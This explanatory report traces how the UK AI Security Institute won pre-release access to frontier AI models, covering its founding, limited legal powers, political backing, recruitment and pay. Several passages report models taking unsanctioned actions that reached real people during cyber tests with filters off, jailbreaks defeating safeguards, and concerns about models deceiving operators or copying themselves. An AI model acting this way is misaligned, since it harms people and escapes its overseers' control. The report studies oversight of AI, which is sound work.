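# Money, compute and expertise: what earned the UK AI Security Institute its access to frontier AI companies

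## What a safety institute asks of AI companies, and how its standing can be judged

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Its parent ministry is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose founding paper for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set out three jobs: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and academics. AISI most wants to test models from the frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable general-purpose AI.

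A model evaluation is a systematic attempt to find out what a model can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards hold. DSIT's definition explicitly excludes a pass or fail mark. The founding paper listed four early concerns: models helping people who mean harm, for example with cyberattacks or biological weapons; wider damage to society, such as manipulation; safeguards that a determined user can break; and loss of control, such as a model that deceives its operators or copies itself.

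In some evaluations, evaluators give the model a hard task and record how far it gets. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprinted New York Times report, mentions a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In other evaluations, they attack the model's safeguards, a practice called red teaming. The same report describes four AISI researchers asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but eventually gave them a recipe after they sent it thousands of automated prompts.

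### Why the developer has to agree

Most leading models are closed. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) explain in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that outsiders can use a closed model only through an interface the developer controls, and that the developer keeps the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to itself. Once such a model is on sale, AISI could in principle use it as any customer does, with the public safeguards on and no earlier than anyone else. Before release, AISI can use the model only if the developer gives it access to a version, typically an unfinished one.

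Labs have reasons to hesitate before giving outsiders access to their models. Hurel and colleagues list model theft, stolen credentials, accidental exposure and access that continues after the test among the risks. Their work, which Google supported, is about private evaluators, but most of these risks seem to apply to a government tester too.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) state in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and that only legislation could change this. The institute also cannot block a release, even if it finds a serious fault. DSIT wrote in 2023 that the institute was "not a regulator" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions.

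*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the American and Japanese institutes, like Britain's, lacked regulatory power, and treated this as a defining feature of such institutes. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has called for a dedicated regulator that could demand models for testing and set conditions on their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). For now, AISI works through voluntary agreements, which a lab may decline or end without breaking the law.

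### Standing

AISI's access varies by lab and by model. In September 2026 it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 at all, as ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* recounts. The institute's standing, meaning what a lab lets it do, is a better measure than access. Standing covers which models the institute sees, how early and how deeply it sees them, and whether its findings change anything. Outsiders can observe at least part of it.

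Which models AISI tests matters more than how many. Hurel and colleagues report that it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, but that total leaves out the models it never saw, and a lab could hand over a minor model while holding back its strongest. It is more useful to compare the models a lab released with those AISI tested beforehand. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in July 2026 that AISI received "recent core frontier models" from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. That is a strong claim, though its wording does not necessarily cover every model.

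A safety institute also needs time. Pre-deployment access (permission to test a model before its public release) is of little use if testing starts the day before launch, because the lab has no chance to fix anything. It is hard to tell from outside when testing began. According to The New York Times, AISI released findings six days after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. This shows that the institute can publish quickly, but not when it first got access to the model.

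How much a tester can learn about a model depends partly on whether its safeguards are on. With them on, the tester can find out whether they break, but will learn less about what the model could do without them. For a set of cyber tests in July 2026, AISI switched off the labs' cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block requests for help with hacking, and gave the models internet access. eWeek reports that the models took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and that some of these actions reached real people and outside systems. AISI identified no real-world harm, but the episode shows why a lab would want to know a good deal about a tester before providing a model in that state.

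Depth also depends on information that the public does not have. Hurel and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where the evaluator sends queries and reads the answers, from grey-box access, which adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access, which includes the weights, training data and development documents. It is unclear where AISI sits on this scale. AISI claims on its website to have "privileged access" to the labs' development approaches, but the New York Times reported in 2026 that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and created. Both could be true if "development approaches" means, for instance, safeguard design but not the training recipe. Since the first claim is AISI's description of its own strengths and the second is a single sentence in a newspaper, it would be rash to assume white-box access.

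The last thing to judge is what the lab does with AISI's results. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the faults his team finds and report back. He is well placed to know, but he is also an interested party. A lab's own statement naming the fault and the repair would be stronger evidence, and a postponed launch would be stronger still. Outsiders can check only some of this, because AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies.

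### How money, computers and skill might lead to access

AISI's supporters tend to attribute its access to technical credibility, meaning a lab's belief that an institute's tests are competent, secure and useful. This belief is held inside companies, so it can't be inferred from an institute's staff list or budget. Resources can at best help create it, and each does so in a different way.

AISI gives its budget as £66 million a year, which pays for salaries, equipment and outside research. The money doesn't directly secure access to AI companies, but funding committed over several years gives a lab some assurance that the people who tested one model will still be there for the next.

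Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models. AISI claims priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of it through the AI Research Resource, the UK's publicly funded AI supercomputers, and a related national programme. This could help AISI gain access to a lab's unreleased models, but only indirectly. If the developer keeps the weights, the model runs on computers the developer chooses, and AISI cannot use a public supercomputer in Bristol instead. AISI can use its own machines to run openly published models and research better testing methods, which could improve its tests.

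In-house expertise helps an institute gain access most directly. AISI says that it has more than 100 technical staff and that its leaders have run teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People like that can design tests that a lab would recognise as good, and handle an unreleased model without leaking it. DSIT also argued in 2023 that only a government can test for some national security dangers, because the tests draw on very sensitive information.

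Outside assessments can help a lab in three ways, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body cited by Hurel and colleagues. Outsiders can supplement the lab's own capacity, which saves it work. They can apply independent methods, which may reveal faults the lab missed. They can also confirm that the lab's own evaluations were sound, which supports its public claims. The first two uses require good tests, but the third mainly requires that other people trust the tester, and they might trust a government body even if its tests were mediocre. So a lab's willingness to work with AISI is not by itself evidence that the lab thinks highly of AISI's science.

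Statements about trust are similarly ambiguous. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* argues that hiring from DeepMind and other leading labs "helped build trust with companies", and Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, crediting "trusted relationships" for the institute's ability to test important models. The labs may trust the recruits' competence, or they may just know them. Araujo and colleagues noted that critics saw the early institutes' closeness to industry as a threat to their impartiality, which is a worry only if that trust rests partly on relationships.

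### Other reasons a lab might say yes

The prime minister's backing is the most obvious rival explanation for AISI's access. A company may hand over a model because it does not want to refuse a head of government. According to The New York Times, AISI originated in a 2023 meeting at Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that Andy Burnham, prime minister in late 2026, also spoke to the leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and asked AI companies to work with AISI.

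Labs may also cooperate to keep the arrangement voluntary. In 2026, Narayan declined to rule out legislation, and a company that expects a law has a reason to show that it isn't needed.

AISI's links to the intelligence services could matter in their own right. Adam Beaumont, its interim director before de Zoete, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and labs that worry about spies and hackers may value contact with people who know what those adversaries are doing. These links are hard to separate from AISI's expertise, since some of what it knows comes from them.

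A lab might give the institute access out of self-interest, even without the institute's money, compute and expertise. Outside testing can reassure customers, spread the blame if something goes wrong, and make a contested release easier to defend.

Permission from Washington is another possible explanation for AISI's access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes an executive order of June 2026 that envisaged labs voluntarily giving the US government a preview of certain models before any other trusted partner. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Permission differs from the other explanations because it can account for a lab's refusal to share, but not for the decision to share by a lab that is free to do so.

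### Three tests

These explanations are compatible, and probably several are partly true. But they predict different things. One test is whether access came before or after capacity. Another is whether better-resourced institutes get more access than those in other countries. A third is whether access changes within one country when its politics shift but its institute's capacity does not.

| Explanation | Timing | Comparison between countries | Change within one country |
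|---|---|---|---|
| Technical credibility | Access widens after the institute hires experts and produces useful results | Institutes with more money, compute and skill see more | Access survives a change of government if the team stays |
| Prime minister's backing | Access dates from summits and meetings, even before there is a team | Institutes with an interested head of government see more | Access weakens under a leader who cares less |
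| Prospect of legislation | Access widens when a law looks close | Places with AI laws, or credible plans for them, see more | Access shrinks when ministers drop a bill |
| Intelligence links | Access comes first for cyber and weapons testing | Close security allies of the US see more | Access lasts while the agencies cooperate, whoever governs |
| Labs' own interest | Access clusters around releases that need defending | Respected testers get similar access, public or private | Access differs from lab to lab under the same government |
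| US permission | Access stops and resumes with decisions in Washington | The American institute sees models first, and foreign ones lose access together | Access falls although nothing in Britain has changed |

None of these ways to judge an institute's standing is fully reliable. Timing is hard to interpret because researchers learn to test frontier models by testing them. An early promise of access won by a prime minister could give an institute the practice that later earns it deeper access on merit. The dates of the promise, the first real test and the first test with safeguards off should therefore be considered separately.

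Comparisons between countries are limited because there are only perhaps a dozen institutes. Britain also had several advantages at once, so the effect of its money is hard to separate from that of its early start. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was due to receive only about $10 million in 2026, according to The New York Times, but it is part of the US government, whose laws OpenAI and Anthropic operate under. If CAISI has as much access as AISI, or more, that could mean that money matters little, or that being in the companies' home country makes up for a small budget.

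Comparing one country before and after a change comes closest to an experiment, provided only one factor changes. Even then, a loss of access needs careful interpretation. If a lab withholds a model from a well-funded and competent institute because the lab's own government asked it to, then capacity was not sufficient for access. Capacity might still have been necessary, and it might still determine which foreign institute the lab works with once the government lifts its objection.

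## 2023 and 2024: access promised first, tests later

The timing test compares when Britain acquired people and tools that could test a frontier model with when the labs let those people use one before release. Funding came first, on 24 April 2023, when the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

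Testing those models for dangers was only part of the plan. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers described spending on "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", and expected the first pilots in public services within six months. They wanted "sovereign" British AI capabilities and treated safety largely as a way to help businesses and the public trust the technology. The taskforce, which did not yet have a chair, would report directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan.

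### Three promises and one researcher

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic came to Downing Street the next month. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives the fullest account of the meeting, drawing on two people with knowledge of it. Sunak surprised his visitors by turning from economic opportunity to risk. He invited them to a summit in November and got each of them to agree to let the taskforce test their latest models before release.

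Sunak announced the deal on 12 June in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023). He said the three labs had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". This wording is looser than what the chief executives had reportedly agreed to in May. "Early" access suggests access before a model goes on sale, but a lab could arguably provide "priority" access by putting officials ahead of other customers for a model already on sale. A week later, The Next Web noted in *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

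At this point the British government had almost no expertise in frontier AI. When Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, became the taskforce's chair in June 2023, DSIT had one frontier AI researcher among its roughly 1,500 civil servants, as he recalled in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience in the field and had paused his PhD to join the department in April.

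The labs therefore cannot have promised access because of the quality of the taskforce's tests. At most, they expected good work from a team that Hogarth had yet to hire. A simpler reading is that three chief executives agreed when a prime minister asked them in person, and that agreeing required little of them until somebody worked out the details.

Two of the three labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, had let in an outside tester before Sunak asked for anything. ARC Evals, a small non-profit that was one of the taskforce's first partners, had worked with both to examine, before release, whether their systems could copy themselves and adapt. Sunak therefore made the labs sound more closed than they were when he told the November summit that only the companies themselves had tested the safety of new models until then. His backing may explain why the British government got a promise of access in 2023,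 but the labs seem to have accepted outside testing earlier, and out of self-interest.

### What the labs would not hand over

TIME reported that after the June speech, a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the labs had agreed to. The two sides had negotiated the phrase but none of the technical detail. Officials didn't know whether they would receive a model's weights or be able to run the model on government hardware secure enough for questions about classified subjects. They might get only a link to a model on the company's own computers, where its staff could watch them work.

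The government asked for the weights, and the labs refused. The weights are a lab's most valuable property, and a lab that gave them to one government would find it harder to refuse others, including undemocratic ones. The labs had also spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft. Officials dropped the request once they saw they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and privately conceded that they should never have made it. Relations had become strained, and officials concluded that keeping the labs friendly was more important than pressing them.

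In 2023 a prime minister's backing won general agreement from the labs, but not access to model weights, which they most wanted to protect. This is the best evidence of how far that backing went. It's less clear whether a stronger technical team would have done better. Even in January 2025 AISI lacked the infrastructure and expertise to examine weights for dangers, so it could have made little use of them. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME that the institute would ask again, "more intensely", if it needed them.

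Some researchers worried that if a lab could watch the tests, it might adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour. As a compromise, the labs agreed to keep no logs of the tests on their servers and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed to enter nothing classified. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the testers would ask about a harmless virus instead. Irving reasoned that a model able to give detailed advice on a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one.

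These terms somewhat weaken DSIT's argument that only a government can test for certain national security dangers. A tester who can't type classified information into the model can still use it to choose a good stand-in for it and to judge the answers, but a skilled private biologist could do some of this too. AISI also presumably had to take the labs' word that they kept no logs.

The taskforce publicly announced the companies' commitments before it had finished negotiating access. On 7 September, the day it adopted the name Frontier AI Taskforce, it wrote that the companies had "already committed to giving us deep model access". In its second progress report, dated 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said that it had been working with the companies "to secure this world first model access". The promised access was still not fully in place more than four months after Sunak's speech.

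### How fast the team grew

The team grew quickly in the meantime, but it is hard to tell how quickly because Hogarth measured growth by his researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI. That total rose from 3 in June to more than 50 by early September and 150 by the end of October. It is a poor guide to headcount, because one veteran adds as much as several recent graduates. It also doesn't show whether anyone on the team can design a good test.

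On 5 February 2024, the third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), reported 23 technical researchers with 168 years of combined experience, or about seven years each. Hogarth hoped to have 50 to 60 researchers by the end of the year. The AI Security Institute's website describes the 23 as new researchers taken on since October, but this is hard to reconcile with Hogarth's figures. Combined experience had risen by only 18 years since November, even if a couple of departures held it down, so 23 was probably the whole team.

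The taskforce also drew on outside expertise. It had 11 partner organisations by October 2023 and more than 20 by February 2024. They included Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their users or developers. Through another partner, ARC Evals, the new government body could call on people whom OpenAI and Anthropic had already trusted with unreleased systems.

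Computing power arrived more slowly. The taskforce first relied on Downing Street's data science team for it. At the time of the November summit, the UK government tripled its investment in the AI Research Resource to pay for two new supercomputers, but these were not due to run until summer 2024.

### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley Park

Sunak's summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, nine companies (by Hogarth's count) met the leaders of ten countries and the EU to discuss testing. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and xAI were there along with the three labs that had made the June promise. In his *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release and welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models".

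The written text, *Safety Testing* (2023), which the UK government issued as chair of the session, is more cautious. In it, the participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating on tests, and accepted that outside evaluations should happen both before and after release. No company committed to giving a specific model to a specific institute by a set date.

The text also divides responsibility between governments. They recognised their growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries", and said they would work with other governments "as appropriate". On a natural reading, this gives the US government the leading role for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are American, and possibly for Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company. Another clause preserved governments' responsibility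 to protect their citizens from models deployed in their countries, which gave Britain a basis for asking to test American systems. When the White House asked labs in September 2026 to hold new models back from AISI, it could have found some support for its priority in this text, which Britain had issued.

AISI opened at the summit and took over the taskforce's research team, but it did not automatically inherit the taskforce's access. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in the founding paper that it would "seek" the same access from the companies for the new institute. The department also offered to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 budget as an annual amount for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

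The £100 million is a poor guide to how much money the testers had. TIME treats the whole sum as AISI's, but the taskforce was also responsible for finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening national capability, and DSIT kept those two jobs itself when it created the institute.

The labs' leaders praised the institute at its launch, before it had published any results. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "poised to make important contributions" to measuring risks from frontier systems.

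### The first tests and the complaints about access

By 5 February 2024, according to Hogarth, AISI had begun testing "models from leading AI companies" before their release. His next report, the AI Safety Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (May 2024), made the narrower claim that AISI had run its tests on "a frontier model before it was deployed", as the chancellor had announced in that year's Budget.

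The model was probably Google's Gemini Ultra. Three people told TIME that AISI had tested it before launch, and two of them said the test found no previously unknown significant risks. The Verge's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, a short note on a February 2024 Financial Times report, also mentions that the institute had access to Gemini Ultra before its release.

That note records complaints from the companies too. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing AISI to say how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk. Even a lab that thought highly of AISI's researchers might hesitate to send them a model if it couldn't tell whether the testing would delay its release. AISI could not block a release, so the second question was perhaps more about publicity and future regulation than about a ban.

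In May, AISI gave outsiders their first chance to judge its work by publishing results from tests it had run in April on publicly available models. It tested four models, according to a later summary by the AI Safety Institute. The tests covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and the strength of the models' safeguards. Some models could supply knowledge useful for both good and harmful purposes, but they struggled in other areas. Even basic jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, worked on them. AISI needed no special permission from the labs for any of this, which shows that an institute can begin to earn a reputation without privileged access.

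AISI also released Inspect, the software it uses to run its evaluations, as open source. Testers use Inspect to measure particular capabilities of individual models. Because the code is public, a lab that doubts one of AISI's results can, at least in principle, check how the software works and try a similar test itself. TIME reported that by January 2025 Inspect had become popular with businesses and other governments.

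AISI's staff had also built AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps) that ranked in the top three on GAIA, a popular benchmark for AI assistants. This got less attention and is a minor achievement for a government institute, but engineers at a lab would recognise the skill it required.

AISI now had more than 30 technical researchers, up from 23 in February. It also announced an office in San Francisco, to recruit there and work closely with the Americans. The office would bring some staff much nearer to the labs, so it would probably strengthen both AISI's expertise and its relationships. It's hard to say which would matter more for access.

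Within days, on 28 May, Parliament published the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), in which MPs questioned whether the labs were keeping their word. They praised AISI's "impressive and growing" team, Research Professional News reported, but were "concerned" by suggestions that the institute had been unable to test unreleased models. Computer Weekly quoted their warning that, "if true, this would undermine the delivery of the institute's mission".

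Rowe's *MPs on AI* omits the MPs' "if true" and states that AISI had been unable to access some developers' models. The committee's announcement, as carried by Wired-Gov, refers only to "suggestions" about "some developers' models". Rowe also described refusal as a breach of the Bletchley agreement, which makes the agreement sound firmer than it was. A lab that withheld a model would have gone against the spirit of Bletchley, and against Sunak's description of it, without breaking any explicit undertaking in the text.

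About a week earlier, Hogarth had given a more positive account, writing of "real engagement from the leading companies" on testing before release. His account and the suggestions that worried the MPs would both be fair if one or two labs had given the testers access while others were still in talks. He had mentioned only one frontier model that AISI had tested before deployment, and nine companies had taken part in the Bletchley session.

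The MPs asked the government to confirm which models AISI had tested before release, what the tests were, what the results were, whether developers had changed anything as a result, and which developers, if any, had refused. After an election, Parliament published the response, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI): Government Response* (2025), on 10 January 2025. Six days later, TIME reported that AISI often did not disclose its results or whether companies had acted on them, and that AISI gave security and intellectual property as its reasons.

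Ministers took much the same position a year later. A parliamentary question in January 2026 asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same access as Google DeepMind had for its Gemini 3 model. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it can test. He said more that July, naming three companies. Evidence about which labs kept AISI waiting in early 2024 still comes largely from what the labs choose to disclose and what insiders tell reporters.

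Even in its hedged form, the episode suggests that capacity alone does not bring access, because the MPs who admired the team also thought it plausible that some labs were denying it access.

### Testing alongside the Americans

The clearest cases of AISI getting access in practice are from late 2024, when it tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI. The two governments had signed a memorandum that spring to make their testing compatible, and in August the US institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before release.

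The testers measured, among other things, Claude's safeguards and its skill at software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research. Claude did better at the engineering tasks than any other model the two institutes had tested, but the testers found that jailbreaks could "routinely" get round its safeguards. The engineering result is arguably more interesting to a lab, because Anthropic can measure its own model but can't easily compare it with rivals' unreleased systems. An institute that works with several labs could potentially make that comparison.

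The AI Security Institute dates its evaluation of o1 to 18 December 2024. According to TIME, testers looked for signs that o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Ultra could advise someone on making a biological weapon or a computer virus, using harmless substitutes for the dangerous subject matter.

The 2023 terms for what the testers could see seem to have stayed in place. The testers had something close to what Hurel and colleagues call black-box access, to a model on the lab's computers. TIME does not give the number of days they had with either model, so it is unclear from its account whether the labs had time to fix anything before launch. Irving said that evaluations could not rule out all risks, that greater confidence would take "a lot more resources", and that some of the necessary experiments could happen only inside the labs "at least with the current level of access".

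Both companies mentioned AISI's tests in their launch documents. This is better evidence than a claim by AISI alone, because it comes from the companies that granted access.

By January 2025 AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch. Most of what it had learned about frontier AI may therefore have come from models that had already been released.

### Applying the timing test

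| Date | Capacity | Access |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million announced for a taskforce with no chair | None announced |
| May–June 2023 | One frontier AI researcher at DSIT | Three labs promise "early or priority access" |
| September 2023 | More than 50 years of combined experience | Labs have refused to hand over weights; taskforce cites a commitment to "deep model access" |
| October 2023 | 150 years of combined experience; 11 partners | Taskforce still working to secure access |
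| November 2023 | AISI opens, with funding planned to 2030 | Nine companies back testing before release, in general terms |
| February 2024 | 23 technical researchers | Testing before release has begun |
| May 2024 | More than 30 technical researchers; first published results; Inspect released | AISI reports one frontier model tested before release; MPs ask about refusals |
| Late 2024 | Joint testing with the US institute under way | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tested before release |

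The companies promised access before the tests took place, which supports political backing as the explanation for their promises. The prospect of legislation is a weaker explanation, because Sunak's government wanted only light regulation of AI.

The tests began after the team had formed, but this does not show that technical credibility earned the access. AISI needed staff to test models, so working access would have followed the first hires under any of the explanations, even if the labs had thought the new staff mediocre. Growth in access after AISI had shown what it could do would be better evidence, and the record on this is mixed. The first pre-release test came months before AISI published any results or released Inspect. Google may have been impressed by the recruits, or by the demonstrations that the taskforce gave at Bletchley Park, but it had no public record of testing to go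 on. The tests of o1 and Claude fit the credibility explanation better, because by then the labs could read AISI's results and examine its software.

Public supercomputers played no part in winning the first access, as they weren't due to start until the summer of 2024.

In October 2023 the taskforce expected a handful of companies to finish training much stronger models in the first half of 2024, and at Bletchley Park AISI's first milestone was to be ready for them. Some of the delay between the promise of access and the tests may have occurred because the labs' release schedules left few new models to hand over. In that case, the delay is weak evidence that the labs were reluctant or the team inexperienced.

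The timing also doesn't show how much of AISI's access came from its skill and how much from its links to the intelligence services. The director of GCHQ joined the taskforce's advisory board in its first months, before any test had taken place.

The general election of July 2024 provides slightly better evidence that AISI had by then become useful in its own right. Sunak, its most important political supporter, lost. If the labs had been cooperating mainly as a favour to him, their interest should have faded, yet the o1 test took place under his successor, Keir Starmer. However, Labour had promised "binding regulation" of the companies that develop the most powerful models, which gave those companies a new reason to show that voluntary testing worked. The Americans also took part in both joint tests, so the labs' decision to grant access did not necessarily reflect their view of the British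 team alone.

Sunak's backing and the team's expertise are hard to separate as causes of the access, because his backing also paid for the team. He announced the £100 million, had the chair report to him, and released a senior official from his own private office, Ollie Ilott, to run the taskforce. Hogarth was offering researchers the chance to work inside government on the labs' own models, and the promise of access made that offer more credible. Britain had both the promises and the team in 2023 and 2024, so separating their effects would require a government that had the labs' promises but never built a team, or a similarly skilled team that no prime minister had championed.

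## How the institute hired researchers from AI companies and universities

By May 2024 AISI had a budget, the prime minister's support and just over 30 technical researchers. It wanted many more, and was recruiting from the same small pool as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Unlike those companies, it had to follow civil service hiring rules.

### Why the usual process didn't work

A government department normally fills a post through fair and open competition. It advertises the job at a set grade, considers everyone who applies and picks the best candidate. This makes it harder for ministers and officials to give jobs to their friends, but it is slow.

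AISI's search for a director in June 2026 gives an idea of its hiring process. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* advert asked for a CV and a statement of up to 750 words, which officials would sift. Shortlisted candidates would then face a "fireside chat", a take-home task, an exercise with staff, a panel interview and security vetting. In August, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) named Henry de Zoete as the new director, about eleven weeks after the date on the candidates' information pack. If he was hired through that competition, the process took about that long for someone DSIT already knew well. Trendall's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026) had reported in March that he was advising the department part-time.

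The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) says that the people AISI wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Commission regulates civil service hiring, so its account of how the labs recruit is second-hand, and a week seems fast even for a technology company. Even if labs usually take longer, a researcher with an offer from one would probably not wait eleven weeks.

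Pay was the other obstacle. *Recruiting and Retaining Civil Service Technologists* (Jarnecki and Buckley, 2025), by two researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, puts the median salary in the civil service's digital and data profession at £43,350. In one of its examples, a lead expert at the National Cyber Security Centre would earn around £60,000 with every available top-up, while senior cyber experts in private companies could expect £80,000 to £120,000. The government also took nearly three years to find a chief digital and information officer, partly because one of its more generous allowances could go only to people who were already officials.

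### The exemption from open competition

Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 allows the Civil Service Commission to exempt a post from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it, or if the post belongs to a government employment scheme. Its *Exceptions* page lists ten kinds of case, including temporary appointments, secondments and highly specialist skills.

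Departments can make most temporary appointments without the Commission's approval, though the Commission audits them. They need approval in advance if the post's rank or salary reaches Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service, the grade of a Whitehall director. The band probably starts at £100,000, the lowest figure in the advert for AISI's director. AISI would therefore probably need approval to pay an engineer that much, even one who managed nobody.

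AISI took its problem to the Commission in 2024. DSIT argued in its business case that it had to set up the team quickly to meet an urgent goal and could not find the necessary AI skills elsewhere in government. AISI and the Commission piloted what they called class approvals, in which the Commission agrees in advance to a type of post and a set of conditions. The department can then fill those posts without asking each time.

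The conditions for AISI covered the kind of role and the recruitment process, including several technical and behavioural interviews. Candidates still had to prove they could do the work, but AISI no longer had to hold an open competition for every post.

The Commission allowed only a few appointments at first and monitored them closely. AISI reported back regularly, and the Commission expanded the pilot and raised the number of exceptions DSIT could make. The Commission calls this "earned autonomy", but doesn't say how many exceptions it allowed at any stage. It has since extended the approach to other organisations.

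Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, said the process had let the institute "compete successfully" for people in demand around the world. Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, said it had not lowered standards. Both were describing their own scheme, and neither said how long hiring now takes. Recruits still need security vetting, which a class approval does not speed up.

### Fifteen senior appointments in 2025

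The Civil Service Commission publishes the names of people hired this way at or above the pay threshold. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2*, which covers April to September 2025, has 15 AISI entries, though six have a notification date of 24 October.

Four of the 15 are software engineers or engineering managers, three are research engineers, and another three are researchers. The rest are the head of testing, the head of alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend), a technical programme manager, a technical engagement lead and a chief information security officer. The security post should matter to any lab worried that someone could steal its model from the testers.

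Most of these jobs don't sound like a Whitehall director's, so the people in them are probably on the list because of their pay. The 18 entries from other programmes are all secondments, and two-thirds of them are lawyers seconded to the competition regulator. AISI was the only body on the list to use the route for temporary appointments.

AISI probably hired more than 15 people in those months, because the Commission leaves out anyone whose name is confidential or who is paid less than the threshold.

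All 15 appointments last 24 months, so the earliest should end around spring 2027. An extension at this level needs the Commission's permission. AISI's long-term funding therefore gives labs less assurance than it appears to, because the people who handled their models may have left.

### What AISI pays

The Stack, a technology news site, reported that AISI advertised jobs at £85,000 to £135,000 when it opened in November 2023. The average civil servant in London earned about £39,000. A later advert, Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, lists technical salaries from £65,000 to £145,000, depending on level. Each salary consists of a base and a "technical talent allowance". At the top level, the base is £68,770 and the allowance is £76,230.

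The highest salary is for the chief research officer, a post that AISI advertised in June 2026 alongside that of director. The two lead the institute as equals, but the salary in AISI's *Chief Research Officer* advert starts £67,500 above the director's maximum, presumably because the labs compete for research leaders and not for people who can run a government body.

| Post | Annual pay | Source |
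|---|---|---|
| Civil service digital and data staff, median | £43,350 | Jarnecki and Buckley |
| Digital role at Grade 7 (a middle-management grade), top of the range in most departments | £78,000 | Jarnecki and Buckley |
| AISI technical staff | £65,000–£145,000 | Tech Nation |
| AISI director | £100,000–£162,500 | AI Security Institute |
| AISI chief research officer | £230,000–£240,000 | AI Security Institute |

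Jarnecki and Buckley report that normal pay restrictions didn't apply to AISI because the government classed its salaries as research and development, which counts as capital spending. They put AISI's top pay at about double the £78,000 available at Grade 7 elsewhere. The highest technical salary in the later advert is 86% above £78,000, so their estimate looks roughly right, although AISI's levels may not match civil service grades.

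The pay figures alone can't confirm why the salaries are high. In its adverts, AISI attributes them to the allowance and to the expertise the jobs require, and doesn't mention research spending. Both explanations could be true if staff receive the extra money through the allowance and the accounting treatment lets AISI afford it.

However, the reclassification can't have removed every restriction. In July 2026 AISI was recruiting someone to work on its technical allowance and on "complex pay proposals", and experience of civil service pay constraints was an advantage. The AI Security Institute's *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* advert calls pay and retention top priorities for the institute's leaders. The salary was £44,620, and new entrants could expect to start at the bottom of the band.

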